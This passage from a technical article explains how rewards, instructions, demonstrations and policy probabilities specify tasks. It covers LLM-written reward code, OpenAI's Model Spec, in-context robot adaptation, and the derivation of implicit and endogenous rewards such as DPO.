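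Another of their theorems shows that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments even though no single reward works in all of them. This seems to contradict the claim that rewards transfer, but the theorem defines a task as a fixed set of acceptable policies. In the blocked-route example, the acceptable policy changes when the wall goes up, while the reward stays the same. The theorem matters more for tasks defined by conduct, such as knocking before entering any room, where people want the behavior itself to stay the same. An instruction may well be the more natural description of those tasks.

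### Reward code written by language models

A system can also use both forms by having a language model translate the sentence into a reward for an optimizer. Two projects from 2023 made this approach well known. Language to Rewards turned task descriptions into settings for the reward functions of simulated robots. Eureka had GPT-4 write reward functions as code, trained policies on them by reinforcement learning, and improved the code over many rounds of evolutionary search. According to *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026), Eureka's rewards were as good as those of human experts in 83 percent of 29 environments, and its tasks included spinning a pen.

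In a more recent system, *MLREF* (2026), the language model's prompt contains the task in words and a template listing variables from the environment, and the model has to return a reward function that uses them. For the cups, it might write code that adds 1 point for each cup whose position is inside the cupboard. The task is interpreted only while the model writes this code. The optimizer then maximizes the reward as written, so the dirty cup ends up on the shelf unless the code excludes it. But a person can read the code, unlike a reward stored in a neural network, and a careful reader might notice the missing case.

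This arrangement changes the old argument because the instruction, rather than the reward, carries over to new environments. Reward code that refers to the cupboard's position is useless in a kitchen with open shelves, but the language model can write new code from the same instruction. The system still has to re-optimize for each new reward, but nobody has to infer that reward from behavior.

Eureka's search can take a lot of computation because each round requires full training runs. It also needs a measure of success to rank the results, so somebody must already be able to score outcomes. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) says earlier systems need human feedback or extensive search because they treat a task as a single piece. Its method divides the task into short subtasks and guides the agent through each. In *Act-Observe-Rewrite*, a coding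 model revises the robot's policy after every trial, without training on a reward. This takes much less computation and time than Eureka, but its peak performance is lower on tasks that benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning.

### A specification that relies on judgment

OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document about how the company wants its models to behave, is a much larger written specification. On October 29, 2026, the company reorganized it around five values, led by faithfulness to human intent. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the company also removed most of the rules about style. The document therefore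 depends even more on the model's ability to interpret it.

In a passage of the Spec that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, OpenAI warns that a model that follows instructions only literally fails in cases that people did not fully anticipate. But a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants replaces their judgment with its own. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model can point out that they might regret it, but it should not treat its prediction of what they will eventually choose as a choice they have already made.

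That rule limits what an agent may do with an inferred reward, even an accurate one. In Ng and Russell's argument, an agent that has recovered what a person wants can optimize for it. Under the Spec, the agent should sometimes present its inference to the person and let them decide.

Writing such a document does not make models follow it. In March 2026, Guo and Wolfe's *Introducing Model Spec Evals* presented tests of how well models do so. OpenAI acknowledged in October that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, and Constantin adds that the company is testing new ways to teach them its values.

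Mowshowitz considers the new version similar to the old one and objects that many of its new examples have obvious answers, so they don't help a reader with difficult cases. Demonstrations in the hall with two exits had the same problem. An example that fits both the literal and the intended reading of a rule gives no evidence about which one the rule's writers meant.

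## Adapting from context instead of re-optimizing a reward

Paxton (2026), in *In-Context Learning Results Hint at a “GPT Moment” for Robotics*, argues that a single demonstration specifies a task far more precisely than text does. Some recent policies take a demonstration as part of their input, much as others take an instruction. If such a policy acts well in a new environment with no change to its parameters, it has adapted in context, and there would be no need to re-optimize a reward, even if that might still be possible.

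### Goal inference inside a policy

Suppose the training data cover many tasks, and each example begins with some evidence about its task, such as a separate demonstration. The network has to predict the actions that follow, and it predicts them better if it uses the evidence to work out which task it is in. Behavior cloning then approaches an average like the one for unknown environments, except that the unknown is now the goal:

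$$\pi(a \mid s, c) = \sum_g P(g \mid c)\,\pi_g(a \mid s).$$

Here $c$ is the evidence in the context, $g$ runs over the goals in the training data, and $\pi_g$ is how people act when they pursue $g$.

Take a world with two goals, left and right, each equally common in training. A demonstrator heads toward the goal 90 percent of the time and the other way 10 percent of the time. After one leftward demonstration, Bayes' rule gives

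$$P(\text{left} \mid \text{one leftward move}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.1} = 0.9.$$

A policy that copies the demonstrators then goes left with probability $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$. A second demonstration raises the probability of a left goal to about 0.99 if it is also leftward, or returns it to 0.5 if it is rightward.

Now suppose the goal is up, which never occurred in training. The sum has no term for it, so no number of demonstrations can help. If the training demonstrators sometimes moved up by mistake, equally often under both goals, a hundred upward demonstrations would leave the odds between left and right even, and the policy would go left or right just as it would with no demonstrations.

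This is inference about goals, the problem Russell posed, but it happens inside a policy. The network doesn't produce an explicit reward, and it needs no optimizer afterward because it has already learned how people pursue each goal. The recovery premise remains, though. The same actions may be consistent with different objectives, especially in cluttered scenes (*ICLR*, 2026). Ng and Russell's algorithms resolved this ambiguity by preferring small rewards, while a pretrained policy relies on how common each goal was in its training data.

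An IRL algorithm that can put a reward on any square would have handled "up" easily, because its designers set out the possible goals in advance. Real networks don't keep a list of goals, and they may generalize to goals absent from their data, so the zero in the example is an extreme case. Bayesian inference is also only one account of what these networks do. *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (2026) lists it with two others, circuits called induction heads and learning algorithms that the network runs in its internal activity.

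### Learning from rewards in the context

The evidence in the context can also come from the agent's own trials. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, noted that policies trained to copy experts don't improve with practice. They attributed this to the training data, which contain no examples of learning because an expert who already knows the way never has to search for it. The copier with the hidden wall had the same problem.

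Algorithm Distillation copies learners instead of experts. The researchers ran an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm on many separate tasks and recorded all its runs, from the early, clumsy ones to the later, good ones. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict each action from the actions, observations and rewards before it, across several runs. The training is still behavior cloning, but because the recorded learner improves over time, the network can predict its actions accurately only by modeling that improvement.

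One test environment was a dark room, a nine-by-nine grid in which the agent knew its own position but could find the goal only by reaching it and receiving a reward. In environments like this, the trained network improved from run to run with its parameters fixed, and it needed less experience than the algorithm it had copied. Another test used ten slot machines, with rewards coming mostly from odd-numbered machines in training and mostly from even-numbered ones in the test. Algorithm Distillation handled this switch better than an earlier method that had learned to adapt through reinforcement learning. The same network trained only on experts' runs did poorly with or without the switch.

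*Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Xie and colleagues, 2023) introduced the Decision-Pretrained Transformer a year later. This network receives a set of past moves and rewards from an unknown task and learns to predict the best action, rather than to copy a learner. In the left-or-right world, with nothing in its context, it would give each direction a probability of 0.5 and choose at random. If it went left and found no reward, it would switch to the right. Choosing each action with the probability that it is the best one is called posterior sampling, and it is an efficient way to explore. Lee and colleagues proved that the network does exactly this under some conditions. On slot-machine problems it explored about as well as hand-designed algorithms, though it had trained only to predict the best action. It also handled unfamiliar goals and dynamics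 in simple environments. However, training requires the best action for every training task, so someone has to solve those tasks first.

DeepMind's AdA (*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, 2023) belongs to the same family of methods. Recent work has focused on theory and scale. *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement* (Liang and Lai, 2026) proves that a simplified transformer block can carry out two standard reinforcement-learning updates as it processes its input. It also proves that the block learns those updates if training starts close enough to the solution and the training tasks are rich enough.

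All these systems need rewards in the new environment. In the dark room, only the reward distinguishes the goal from the other 80 squares. In-context reinforcement learning therefore avoids the computation of re-optimizing but still needs a reward. If that reward came from a learned model, a network that adapts well would adapt to the model's errors too. In-context reinforcement learning could even make IRL more useful, since acting on a recovered reward would take little computation if a fixed network could adapt to it within a few runs.

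### Learning from one demonstration

A second family of systems adapts from demonstrations or instructions alone, as π0.7 did with its coaching, without a reward in the new environment. In August 2026 the robotics company Generalist AI presented GEN-1.5, a model that takes in 30 seconds of video and other sensor data and outputs a robot's movements. An operator includes one demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds in that input, recorded with handheld grippers or by the robot itself, and the robot attempts the task immediately. Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* reports an average success rate of 59 percent across ten short tasks, such as opening a jar, working a zipper or taking money out of a wallet.

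The company hadn't trained the model to use demonstrations in this way. The training data were continuous stretches of people's activity, so a prompt that jumps from a demonstration to a different scene was unfamiliar. One possible explanation is that physical work is repetitive, so training on activity such as tightening one screw after another taught the model to continue the pattern.

Ten small parameter updates, using about 50 demonstrations per task, raised the average success rate to 83 percent. Generalist AI acknowledges that skills from a single prompt are more brittle than those from fine-tuning, and compares the process to reminding the model of something it nearly knows. Li (2026), in *Gen1.5模型带来重要进展*, similarly argues that a few seconds of video can't teach a robot how to grasp things, only which of its skills to use now. Li also reports that Jim Fan, who leads robotics research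 at Nvidia, cautions that success depends on how far the new task is from the training data. Generalist AI did not deliberately add the ten tasks to the training data, but it did not choose them for being absent either. If the data contained many zippers, a demonstration with a zipper is closer to selecting a skill the model already has than to teaching it a new one.

A more controlled study measured how much variety a policy needs in training before demonstrations help. In *What Enables In-Context Behavior Prompting for Manipulation?*, Patel, Pekarek and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot on up to 2,000 computer-generated drawings. They then showed it one recording of a person drawing a new figure and had it reproduce the figure on a board turned to a different angle. Its error on new figures kept falling until the training set held roughly 1,000 drawings. For a fixed number of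 training demonstrations, including more drawings worked better than including more demonstrations of each drawing. With the full training set, the error was 80.7 percent lower than for a policy that saw only the finished picture.

The new figures consisted of lines and curves, like the training drawings. Patel and colleagues also tested new tabletop tasks, but these combined familiar skills too, so it remains unclear whether one demonstration can teach an entirely new skill. When they examined which part of the demonstration the network used at each moment, they found that it followed the recording step by step and treated each part as a small sub-goal. At least when drawing, the policy may be inferring little more than the next stroke.

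Skild AI's S1, also from August 2026, appears to infer more. In one trial, the demonstrator watered a plant from a watering can, but the robot had only a cup of water and used that. Skild AI's *Introducing S1* also describes tasks of up to ten minutes that were not in the training data, including cooking a pancake. On unfamiliar tasks, policies prompted with a video succeeded in 66 percent of steps, compared with 9 percent for otherwise identical policies prompted with language. People stepped in after each failure so the robot could attempt the later steps. If each step succeeded independently 66 percent of the time, a robot working alone would finish a ten-step task in about 1.6 percent of attempts.

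Most of these tests changed the task, but one test of S1 changed only the surroundings. Skild AI kept the demonstration fixed and made the robot's scene less and less like it. The policy still worked when the objects were moved by up to 30 centimeters or replaced with others that had the same use. Its success dropped significantly only when the new layout forced the robot to do half of its actions with the other arm. A reward for finishing the task would still have been valid in that layout, but some of the demonstrated movements were now wrong. A person could record a new demonstration for the layout in minutes, but then the person would be working out the new plan instead of the policy.

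Results are mixed when a general language model controls the robot directly. *Recursive Video In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot* (2026) cites work in which a single demonstration brought no overall gain. But 机器之心's *看一遍就会，三星&上交提出RoboICL新方法，GPT-6 Astra多项机器人操控评测全面领先* (October 2026) reported that RoboICL, a method from Samsung and Shanghai Jiao Tong University, achieved leading scores on several manipulation tests. RoboICL gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a few demonstrations and a running record of what the robot has done and what has changed, without changing the model's parameters.

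### One demonstration followed by practice

Policies that adapt from demonstrations alone cannot improve through their own experience. In *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt*, Kowshik, Venkataraman and colleagues (2026) measured how much practice adds. They took π0.5, which had not been fine-tuned on the test tasks, fine-tuned it on one demonstration of each task, and then let it practice. The reward was −1 for every step until the task was done, so the robot did best by finishing quickly. Their method, MIDAS, leaves the fine-tuned policy fixed and trains a small second network to alter the policy's proposed actions, using an estimate of how much reward each action will lead to.

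The table gives average success rates in percent. LIBERO-Long consists of longer LIBERO tasks, RoboCasa is a set of simulated household tasks, and the real robot did two tasks with small objects.

| Training on the new task | LIBERO-Long | RoboCasa | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | – |
| Copying one demonstration | 33.5 | 22.2 | 33.5 |
| Also copying its own successful attempts | 39.0 | 34.0 | – |
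| Also practicing with a reward (MIDAS) | 91.2 | 89.3 | 73.5 |

The RoboCasa averages leave out a dishwasher task on which every method scored zero. The difference between the last two rows matters most for the old argument. In both, the robot practiced and received a signal when it succeeded. Training it to repeat its successes helped only a little, while optimizing the reward more than doubled the success rate.

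The demonstration was just as necessary. When Kowshik and colleagues skipped it and began practice with the original π0.5, the robot never succeeded, because it never reached the reward it needed to learn from. The failed trial-and-error learners in the simulated houses had the same problem. Here, imitation solved it by bringing the robot close enough to the goal for the reward to be useful. The researchers specified that reward themselves, as a test of whether the task was finished, rather than inferring it from the demonstration.

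### Comparison with re-optimization

None of these robot studies tested a demonstration-prompted policy and a reward-driven learner on the same tasks, so their success rates cannot be compared directly. However, the two approaches differ enough in the resources they need and the ways they fail for those differences to be compared.

In-context adaptation is much faster once the model exists. When Skild AI tested an unfamiliar task, potting a plant, the robot started moving 11 minutes after recording began. The real robot that Kowshik and colleagues trained needed five to six hours of practice to raise its success rate on the harder task from 27 to 80 percent. But most of the computation for in-context adaptation happens earlier. GEN-1.5 had been training for more than eight months, which makes sense for a model that will do thousands of tasks but not for a robot that will do only one.

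Long contexts also require a lot of computation. A full learning history can run to millions of steps, and a transformer's computation grows with the square of its input length, as *Scaling Algorithm Distillation for Continuous Control with Mamba* (2025) notes. That work replaces the transformer with an architecture that needs less computation, and *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation* (2026) uses a recurrent one. Extra reasoning can only partly substitute for experience. In *Convergence and Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Chain of Thought*, Xie, Chandra and colleagues (2026) studied a simplified transformer that estimates how good a policy is. Its error shrank quickly as it wrote more reasoning steps, but the amount of experience in its context limited how low the error could go.

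Skild AI estimates that a language-prompted policy needs fine-tuning on about 380 demonstrations of a new task to match S1 with one demonstration in context. With 2,000 demonstrations, the fine-tuned policy reached 86 percent, while S1 stayed at 66 percent. So further training is still worthwhile for a task that a robot will repeat all day. MIDAS also needs only one demonstration, but it requires hours of practice and a reliable signal that the task is done.

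Re-optimization has its clearest advantage where nobody has demonstrated the right behavior. Kowshik and colleagues compared the actions that each method proposed at one moment that decided whether a task succeeded. Copying successful attempts, or steering the copied policy toward better outcomes, produced actions that were almost identical to those the policy already favored, and these failed. MIDAS found an action that worked, and it was about 40 times further from the policy's usual range than any of the failed ones.

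In-context policies can do more than replay demonstrations. Given separate recordings of unzipping a pouch and taking out money, GEN-1.5 did both in a row and supplied the movements in between, whereas π0.5 had usually stopped after the first of two tasks. But those connecting movements may well be common in GEN-1.5's training data. Algorithm Distillation can search for a goal that no demonstration reveals, though so far mainly in small environments.

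MIDAS searched near its one demonstration, though in theory an optimizer can find any behavior that earns a high reward. When Kowshik and colleagues swapped the starting positions of two objects, the trained policy's average success on five tasks fell from 88.7 percent to zero. The reward still described the task correctly, so under the old argument the fix would be more training in the new layout. This worked for smaller changes of position, where gradually widening the range of starting positions during training gave the policy most of the robustness of one trained on 50 demonstrations.

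The two approaches also differ in how easy their failures are to notice. Patel and colleagues trained a policy on only three ways of folding a sweater, then used a demonstration to ask for each one. When the demonstration showed a fold from the bottom up, the robot made that fold in 15 of 25 trials. In six others it competently folded the right sleeve instead. A policy prompted with words made the correct fold all 25 times, probably because a demonstration carries more irrelevant detail, such as how long it took. In those six trials, the demonstration-prompted robot had the skill but had inferred the wrong goal, and someone who didn't know which fold to expect would have seen nothing wrong.

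When a learner optimizes the intended reward, such a mistake is easy to see because the wrong fold gets a low score. A faulty learned reward can make the mistake even harder to notice than it was with the sweater-folding policy, because it can give bad work a high score. An in-context policy produces no score, so a person has to judge its goal from what it does, unless the probabilities it assigns to its actions can serve as a score.

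## Rewards contained in a policy's probabilities

Several methods published since 2023 compute a reward function directly from a trained policy's probabilities, which seems to remove the choice between learning a reward and learning a policy. They rest on the same short calculation of the best policy under a reward and a penalty.

### The best policy under a penalty

Companies that train a language model on a reward seldom let it maximize that reward freely. They keep a copy of the model from before this stage, called the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and subtract a penalty when the new policy $\pi$ departs from it. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ with reward $r(x,y)$, the new policy maximizes

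$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The average of the log ratio is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two policies. It is never negative and is zero only if the two policies are the same.

To find the best policy, write $r$ as $\beta\log e^{r/\beta}$ and combine the logarithms. The objective becomes

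$$-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right].$$

The denominator gives each answer a positive weight, but the weights don't add up to 1. Let $Z(x)$ be their sum. Dividing each weight by $Z(x)$ gives a proper policy:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}.$$

The objective is now $\beta\log Z(x)$ minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$. The first term is the same for every policy, and the KL divergence is smallest when $\pi=\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ maximizes the objective.

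Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers and $\beta=1$.

| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | Weight | New probability | Log ratio, new to reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.18 | −1.03 |
| B | 0.30 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.29 | −0.03 |
| C | 0.20 | 2 | 1.48 | 0.53 | 0.97 |

The weights add up to 2.79, and the new policy picks C about half the time. With a weaker penalty of $\beta=0.5$, it would pick C about 80 percent of the time. In every row, the log ratio is the reward minus 1.03, the logarithm of 2.79. Someone who knew only the two policies could therefore recover the rewards, up to a constant.

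### Direct preference optimization

Solving the formula for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) used this in *Direct Preference Optimization* to avoid needing a separate reward model. The formula for human comparisons uses only the difference between the two answers' rewards, and both answers have the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. In the table, C's log ratio and reward are both 2 higher than A's, so the log ratios and the rewards predict the same preference.

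Direct preference optimization (DPO) adjusts the policy's probabilities until these predictions fit the choices people made. It uses no reinforcement learning. In tests with models of up to 6 billion parameters, it did at least as well as the usual two-stage method at controlling sentiment, summarizing and dialogue.

The scaled log ratio is called the policy's implicit reward. Rafailov and colleagues proved that under mild conditions any reward function can take this form, apart from an amount that depends only on the prompt. An implicit reward can therefore rank answers only if they respond to the same prompt.

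If we optimize the implicit reward with the same reference policy and the same $\beta$, we get the same policy back. A smaller $\beta$ would only shift more probability toward answers that already had a high ratio of policy probability to reference probability.

The mathematics also does not show that the reward is a good one. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) point out in *From r to Q* that every language model is optimal for some reward, so a model that writes gibberish is optimal for a reward that favors gibberish. How well an implicit reward matches what people want depends on the training evidence, which in DPO is the human comparisons.

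### Scores for single tokens

*From r to Q* also extends the calculation from whole answers to single tokens. The state $s$ is the text so far, the action $a$ is the next token, and the next state $s'$ is the same text with that token added. Let $V(s)$ be the most that a policy can still earn from $s$ after paying the penalty. Choosing $a$ is then worth $r(s,a)+V(s')$. If we repeat the calculation for one token with this sum in place of the reward, $\beta\log Z$ turns out to be $V(s)$ itself, so that

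$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)} = r(s,a) + V(s') - V(s).$$

The right-hand side is the original reward shaped by the potential $V$, so over a whole answer the shaping terms cancel except for the value at the prompt.

A model trained only on comparisons of whole answers can therefore score each word. Rafailov and colleagues took a correct summary of a post about a job interview and changed the offer from 38,000 to 250,000 and the job from entry-level to management. The DPO model's token scores changed at both errors but barely changed elsewhere. They showed only selected examples and did not measure how often this works.

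They also showed that searching a DPO policy for its most probable answer amounts to searching for high reward, with a penalty for text that is unlikely under the reference policy. They tested this on summarization with beam search, which keeps several partial answers at each step and extends the most probable ones. Keeping five partial answers raised the summaries' win rate by 10 to 15 percent, with GPT-4 as the judge. With more than five, the summaries became much longer and the win rate fell. They took this as a sign of overoptimization, so a reward can be overoptimized even without a separate reward model.

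### Next-token prediction as inverse reinforcement learning

DPO still needs human comparisons. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) argued in *Generalist Reward Models* that any model trained by next-token prediction already contains a reward, which they called the endogenous reward.

Before a network outputs probabilities, it gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit. Exponentiating the logits and dividing by their sum turns them into probabilities. Li and colleagues began with an existing IRL method, inverse soft Q-learning. It looks for a function $Q(s,a)$, the total future reward of choosing $a$ in $s$, that maximizes the average over the data of

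$$Q(s,a) - \alpha\log\sum_{a'} e^{Q(s,a')/\alpha},$$

where $\alpha$ reflects how random the expert is. This expression is $\alpha$ times the log probability that a network with logits $Q/\alpha$ gives to the token $a$. Maximizing it is therefore the same as next-token prediction, and a trained model's logits, scaled by $\alpha$, are a solution.

The second term in the expression, without its minus sign, is the value $V(s)$ of the current text. Subtracting the value of the next state from $Q$ gives the reward:

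$$\hat r(s,a) = \alpha\log\pi(a\mid s) + V(s) - V(s').$$

Extracting the endogenous reward requires no further training. In the sum over a complete answer, the values again cancel except at the prompt, which leaves $\alpha$ times the log probability of the whole answer plus the prompt's value. That value is the same for all answers to the same question, so the answer the model is more likely to write gets the higher reward.

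A reward taken from a policy's probabilities measures quality only if better text is more common in the training data. Li and colleagues' theory assumes that the writers were near-optimal experts, who choose better continuations with exponentially higher probability. The 2023 DPO paper gives reasons to doubt this for text from the web. A model should be able to recognize a misconception that half of people hold, but it shouldn't repeat it in half its answers on the subject. It should also be able to recognize common programming mistakes, but write code like the few people who avoid them. The assumption is more plausible for a fine-tuning set of carefully chosen answers.

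Next-token prediction also doesn't determine the state values $V(s)$, because adding the same number to every logit changes $V(s)$ but leaves the probabilities unchanged. In practice, $V(s)$ may still contain some information. *Resolving Action Bottleneck* (2026) measured $-V(s)$ in a model playing Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. Its average over the tokens that specified a move had a correlation of 0.54 with how much the reward varied within a group of attempts, but its average over the reasoning tokens had no significant correlation with that variation.

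Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024) had already related the two kinds of training differently in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their version of inverse soft Q-learning is next-token prediction plus a penalty on the square of the reward implied by the policy and its state values. The penalty connects each token to the text that follows it, and setting its weight to zero gives ordinary next-token prediction. Fine-tuning with the penalty matched or improved performance and gave more varied text, with clear gains in accuracy on math. So next-token prediction does solve an IRL problem, but one without this useful penalty.

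### From typical answers to the most probable one

Li and colleagues' main theoretical claim is that reinforcement learning on the endogenous reward reduces compounding errors. Let $H$ be the length of an answer, and let $\epsilon$ be the largest difference between the expert's and the model's log probabilities for any token in any context. They proved that the original model falls short of the expert by at most order $H^2\epsilon$, and that after reinforcement learning it falls short by at most order $H\epsilon$. Making an answer ten times as long raises the first bound a hundredfold and the second tenfold.

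Because the state values cancel, a policy that fully maximizes the endogenous reward always gives the most probable complete answer. This could improve on the original policy. For example, an imitator with a small chance of a fatal mistake at each step would avoid such mistakes by always taking the most probable run, provided that run contained none. But if the most probable answer is wrong, the new policy gives it every time, whereas the original was sometimes right.

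Both results are upper limits, so they don't prove that the new policy is better than the old one. Under the assumptions of the log-loss theorem, a cloned policy's shortfall also grows only linearly when each token's reward has a fixed maximum. The proof for the new policy requires the model's probabilities to be accurate on both the expert's text and the text this policy writes. This is the same accuracy premise, with the model's own probabilities as the learned reward.

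The first experiment tested how well the reward extracted from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct could judge answers. On RM-Bench, it scored the better of two answers higher in 70.2 percent of cases, about as often as the best trained reward model in the comparison. Developers usually train "instruct" models on human preferences as well as by next-token prediction, so this result doesn't isolate what next-token prediction contributes.

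Li and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by reinforcement learning, using the endogenous reward computed from a fixed copy of the model. Its average score on five math benchmarks rose from 33.0 to 38.8, with the largest gain on Minerva, from 12.1 to 22.8. In one published example, the original model digressed into Python code and made up the code's output, while the trained model gave a short, correct solution. This fits the idea that training made such errors less likely. The comparison didn't include sampling the original model with less randomness, which might have had some of the same effect.

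The reward in this experiment also differed from the one in the proofs. Each token's score counted for 5 percent less than the one before, so the fiftieth token had about 8 percent of the first token's weight. With unequal weights, the state values no longer cancel, and the total depends partly on a quantity that next-token prediction does not determine.

Li and colleagues say that repeating the process would not help. The new policy is already optimal for its reward, so extracting that reward again and training on it would give the same policy.

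### Why likelihood favors bland text

A math problem usually has one correct answer, which many probable solutions may reach, but a story has no single best continuation. In *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* (April 2026), Wang, Hou and colleagues studied what happens when a model's own log probability is the reward for writing.

Next-token prediction and this kind of reinforcement learning both raise an average log probability. Next-token prediction averages over what people wrote, so a model does best by matching how often people use each word. Reinforcement learning instead averages over what the policy writes. Suppose three words have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A policy that keeps those frequencies gets an average reward of −1.03 per word, while one that always picks the first word gets −0.69. Wang and colleagues proved that some policy with no randomness is always optimal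 for this reward at each step. They call the resulting drift toward common, formulaic wording triviality bias.

Likelihood was still a useful signal in their experiments. After fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on good writing, they trained it with this reward. Its score for answering open-ended questions rose from 73.7 to 79.0, but its score on a test that includes continuing stories fell from 85.8 to 84.7. Language models graded both tests.

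Three language models also judged which sentences in the fine-tuned model's writing were exceptionally good. These sentences had an average likelihood reward of −1.11, slightly lower than the −1.08 for ordinary sentences. Only 20.7 percent of the judges' choices were among the highest-scoring sentences in each text.

The correction adds a second term, the log ratio of the fine-tuned model to the model before fine-tuning. This term has the same form as DPO's implicit reward but comes from examples of good writing instead of comparisons. It is higher for words more typical of good writing than of text in general, and it gets less weight for words the model is already nearly certain to use. With the correction, the good sentences scored −0.80 and the ordinary ones −0.93, and the share of the judges' choices among the top sentences rose to 35.8 percent. The trained model also wrote better, scoring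 81.1 on open-ended questions and 86.4 on the test with stories.

The log ratio did not work without the likelihood term. A word can be typical of good writing but make no sense where the policy puts it. On a test of long-form writing, a model trained on the log ratio alone scored 76.2, compared with 83.1 before any reinforcement learning and 86.3 with both terms.

### The coherent reward for robots

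The same calculation works for a robot. Watson, Huang and Heess (2023), in *Coherent Soft Imitation Learning*, began with a cloned policy $q$ and a prior policy $p$, which represents how the robot would act without demonstrations. The next state now depends on the physical world and may be random, so the value of an action includes an average over where it leads. With discount factor $\gamma$ and penalty strength $\alpha$, the formula for one step becomes

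$$\alpha\log\frac{q(a\mid s)}{p(a\mid s)} = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[V(s')] - V(s).$$

Watson and colleagues call the left-hand side the coherent reward because the cloned policy is optimal for it from the start. Many other IRL methods train the reward and the policy together, and early errors in the reward can undo what the policy learned by cloning.

Suppose a robot has ten possible actions and the prior gives each a probability of 0.1. In a familiar state, the cloned policy gives the demonstrated action a probability of 0.82 and each of the others 0.02. With $\alpha=1$, the demonstrated action earns a reward of $\log 8.2$, or about 2.1, and any other action earns about −1.6. In an unfamiliar state, the cloned policy should fall back on the prior, so every action earns zero. A robot that has drifted away from the demonstrations can then earn more reward by returning to them.

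The cloned policy contains no instructions for getting back. The robot learns to return by practicing with the reward, and the improvement comes from its experience of the dynamics. This is a real advantage over cloning alone, but the reward doesn't have to contain anything the policy lacked.

The method depends on the policy becoming uncertain in unfamiliar states. An ordinary neural network may be confident there for no good reason, and would then give high rewards to arbitrary actions. Watson and colleagues designed their networks to return to the prior away from the training data.

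### Old dynamics and new text

The coherent reward is a shaped reward whose potential term depends on the dynamics of the training environment. If a robot's arm becomes heavier, the log ratio is still higher for the motor commands that worked with the lighter arm. The rewards attached to moves in the hall with two exits had the same problem. Fu and colleagues called such rewards "heavily entangled" because they depend on the training environment. Practice with the heavier arm may help the robot return to familiar states, but it doesn't correct the reward in those states.

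Text generation avoids this problem because adding a token to a text always produces the same longer text, whatever the subject or reader. The state values therefore cancel over a complete answer. But since no one can change these dynamics, no one can run the classic test of moving a reward and a policy from one environment to another. Success at scoring text does not show that an implicit reward would still work after a change in the physical world.

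The dynamics can change, however, when a language model works as an agent. When it sends a command to a website or program, the reply also becomes part of the text, and an update to that website or program can change the reply to the same command. A reward based on the agent's old probabilities may then favor a command that no longer works.

For ordinary text, "transfer" has to mean something else, such as the reward working on new prompts. A new prompt changes only where a run begins, which is the one change that Skalse and Abate's guarantee for recovered rewards allows. But that guarantee assumes unlimited data, and a real network can be wrong about an unfamiliar subject. The 2023 DPO paper left open how well its policies generalize to unfamiliar inputs compared with policies trained on an explicit reward. An implicit reward can't correct the policy it came from, because both would be wrong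 in the same way.

Transfer can also mean that one model can apply new standards. Li and colleagues prompted the endogenous reward with instructions for four areas (academic work, business, literature and art, and entertainment). In each area, the reward chose the preferred answer most often with the matching instructions, in 63 to 77 percent of cases. With the literature instructions, it chose the preferred academic answer only 32 percent of the time. The standard for each area therefore came from the prompt. *Latent Thinking Optimization* (2025) trained a reward model on a language model's internal activity instead of its output probabilities, and found that the reward model transferred well between subject areas.

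### Guiding another model

An implicit reward can also be transferred from one model to another, which gives it a use that its policy alone doesn't have. Suppose a large model gives two possible next words probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. A small model gave them 0.5 each before preference training and gives them 0.2 and 0.8 afterward. Dividing the small model's later probabilities by its earlier ones gives ratios of 0.4 and 1.6. Multiplying the large model's probabilities by these ratios and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives 0.27 and 0.73, so the large model now favors the second word without further training. The division removes the small model's general habits of wording and leaves what it learned about preferences.

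Rafailov and colleagues showed that this existing technique, proxy tuning, amounts to steering the large model with the small one's token-level implicit reward. The state values could cause trouble because they depend on what the small model can do. If the small model nearly always fails at long proofs, its log ratio may penalize the first line of a proof that the large model would have finished correctly. Ranking complete answers avoids this problem because the state values cancel.

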